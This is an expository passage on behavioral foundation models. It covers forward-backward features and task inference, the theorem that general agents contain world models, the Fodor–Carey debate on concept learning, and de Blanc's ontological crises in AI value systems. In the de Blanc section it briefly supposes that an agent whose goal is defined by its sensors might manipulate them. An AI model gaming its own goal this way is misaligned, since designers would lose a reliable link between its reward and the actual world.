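Another approach is to keep the features and choose $z$ more carefully. The usual method fits the reward as closely as possible on average, so many unimportant states can outweigh the few that earn the most. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) start from this fit and adjust $z$ to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. This improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. Adjusting $z$ can't fix the sorting goal, though, because with any weights the scores of the two sorted states add up to 0, and so do those of the two unsorted states. The sorted states therefore can't both score higher than both unsorted ones.

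Learning useful features is itself difficult. According to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), features trained only to predict their own next values can collapse, becoming too similar to one another. This leaves fewer distinctions that a reward can be based on. A penalty on similarity prevents this, and Dreamer guards against it by training its features to reconstruct the agent's observations.

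Zheng and colleagues found that forward-backward training is also difficult because the policy depends on $F$ while $F$ has to predict what the policy will do. Even in a world with three states and three actions, the method had not settled on the correct answer after 100,000 updates. Their simpler version predicts visits only for the behaviour in the recordings, then improves on that behaviour once. It scored 645 on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 246 for the original method, but slightly lower on tasks with a two-legged robot, 379 compared with 400. The simpler version's gain on the four-legged robot suggests that some of the present shortfall comes from training rather than from limits on what the features can express.

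### Why agents with many goals need a world model

Forward-backward methods compute their policies in advance, which is why the length of $z$ limits them. An agent with an accurate world model could instead plan for each new reward when it is given. That takes more computation, but the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of learned features.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents with broad enough abilities must have learned such a model, whatever their architecture. They make these assumptions:

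- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available.
- The agent observes the full state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, each of which requires one of a given set of states and actions, or a choice between several such sequences.
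- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. An investigator who sees only how the agent acts under different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.2 for agents that can handle 11-step goals and at most 0.02 for those that can handle 1,001-step goals. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does comparatively well on very long goals.

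The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. The investigator asks the agent either to turn left and then have the gate open at most $k$ times in ten pulls, or to turn right and then have it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. It turns right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7, so the investigator can infer that the gate opens roughly two thirds of the time. More pulls give a more precise estimate, which is why the depth of the goals matters.

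The result does not hold for agents that optimise only for the next step, because such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. In a simulated world of 20 states, however, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

One could object that the premise nearly implies the conclusion, since an agent can hardly choose well between such options without some information about the odds. Richens and colleagues answer that the proof needs only $n$ simple goals of this kind, while the resulting model is in principle enough to plan for any goal over the same states. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends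 the result to the conditions in its title.

The theorem does not show that agents form new concepts, because anyone who applies it must first list the possible states and define every goal in terms of them. If the states are the four combinations of colour and side, sorting is the set containing "red, left" and "blue, right", and the theorem assumes that the agent can take this set as a goal. The theorem then implies that the agent has information about how colour and side change, but not that it has information about temperature or an internal feature for "sorted".

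An agent must learn more to handle new settings than to handle new goals. Richens and colleagues combine their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which showed that agents able to adapt when the environment changes must also have learned which variables cause which. An agent can be optimal for every goal in its own environment without knowing this, because different causal models can fit the same probabilities. An agent that is competent at many goals may therefore still fail as the CoinRun agent did when the setting changes.

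### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

If sorting becomes possible only after someone adds the right feature, it matters whether an agent can add that feature by learning. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about the equivalent question for people. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor started from the common view that people learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses. Suppose an experimenter calls some cards "daxes", and a volunteer works out that a dax is any card that is green or square. To test this hypothesis, the volunteer must already be able to think of green, of square and of "or". The volunteer has learned what "dax" means but can't think anything they couldn't think before. Fodor concluded that this kind of learning never adds to what a learner can express, so the basic concepts must be innate. He allowed that experience might trigger a concept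 in some other way, but he did not count that as learning.

The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do learn to express new things, through a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Toddlers first memorize the number words in order, as a list of sounds. Over many months they connect "one", "two" and "three" with small sets they can take in at a glance. Eventually they notice that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it. The word "seven", which had no meaning for them at first, now means exactly seven. According to Carey, neither the list nor the perception of small sets could express this before.

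Critics, including Fodor, answered that the last step is a hypothesis, "the next word means one more", which the child must already be able to form. The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues added that the child's experience up to that point also fits other number systems, including one that starts again from the beginning after some large number. Something besides that experience must therefore lead the child to choose the ordinary number system.

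Both sides describe something real about a neural network. Suppose the robot's $B$ is frozen at colour and side, and the robot searches for the $z$ that best fits its rewards. This is hypothesis testing as Fodor described it, where the hypotheses are all the weighted sums of colour and side. Sorting isn't one of them, so more examples of well-sorted mugs would not help the robot learn it.

Now let training change the weights of $B$ as well, and give $B$ a spare output. On these four states,

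$$\text{colour}\times\text{side} = |\text{colour}+\text{side}| - 1,$$

and a network with one hidden layer of two simple units can compute the right-hand side. Before training, no part of the network tracks whether a mug is sorted. Afterwards one output does, and every later goal can use it. This resembles Carey's account, with the spare output as the placeholder. ReSYNC's invented predicates fit it even better, since the method first specifies how each skill should affect a predicate and only then trains a network to recognise it.

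By the definition used here, the robot has gained a concept, because a new goal can use only what the network computes with its current weights. Fodor could reply that the architecture was able to compute the product all along, and that training only selected one of the functions already available. This is true of what the network could compute with some set of weights, but the definition concerns what it computes with the weights it has.

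Fodor's point still limits what a network can learn. Without the hidden layer, $B$ could only compute weighted sums of colour and side, and no amount of training would produce their product. Modern networks have so many layers that they rarely come near this limit. They can approximate almost any function of their inputs, but not a function of information missing from those inputs, such as the temperature of a sealed flask.

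The more pressing limit is that training may not favour the new feature. Suppose the robot can easily move between the two sorted states but rarely gets from a sorted state to an unsorted one. Then "sorted" helps to predict which states it will visit, so forward-backward training favours including it. If the robot moves among all four states at random, the feature doesn't help with prediction and training doesn't favour it, even though the architecture could compute it easily.

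### When the concepts change

When an agent does revise its concepts, its existing goals may still depend on the old ones. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving the agent unable to tell which situations satisfy the goal.

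De Blanc proposes translating an agent's goal from its old model of the world into its new one. If $U$ assigns a value to each state in the old model, and $\phi$ maps each new state to the old states it most resembles, then the value of a new state is $U(\phi(\text{state}))$, averaged if there are several matches. He rejects defining goals by what the agent senses, even though its sensors can stay the same while its model changes, because the designers care about the world and such an agent might manipulate its sensors instead.

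To find $\phi$, a program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model replace the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four locations and then learns has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

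For other goals in the same corridor, the right result is less clear. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same map would give the five new locations values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to the location next to the right-hand end. That is correct if its designers meant "one step from the right", but not if they meant "third from the left". These were the same place in the old corridor, so the original goal fits both meanings.

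De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it applies only while the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A forward-backward agent faces a similar problem whenever its features change. In the simplest case, retraining only mixes the old features, so $B$ becomes $CB$ for some invertible matrix $C$. The agent then behaves exactly as before if each stored goal $z$ is replaced with $Cz$ and $F$ is adjusted to match. But if the new features no longer include side, the old goal $(0, 1)$ cannot be translated into them.

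Learning new distinctions can also cause problems. Suppose the fetching robot had a single feature for "mug in a person's hand" and now has separate features for its owner and for guests. If it kept its rewarded examples, it can calculate a new $z$ from them. But if it handed mugs only to its owner, the examples can't show whether handing one to a guest also meets the goal, so somebody has to tell it.
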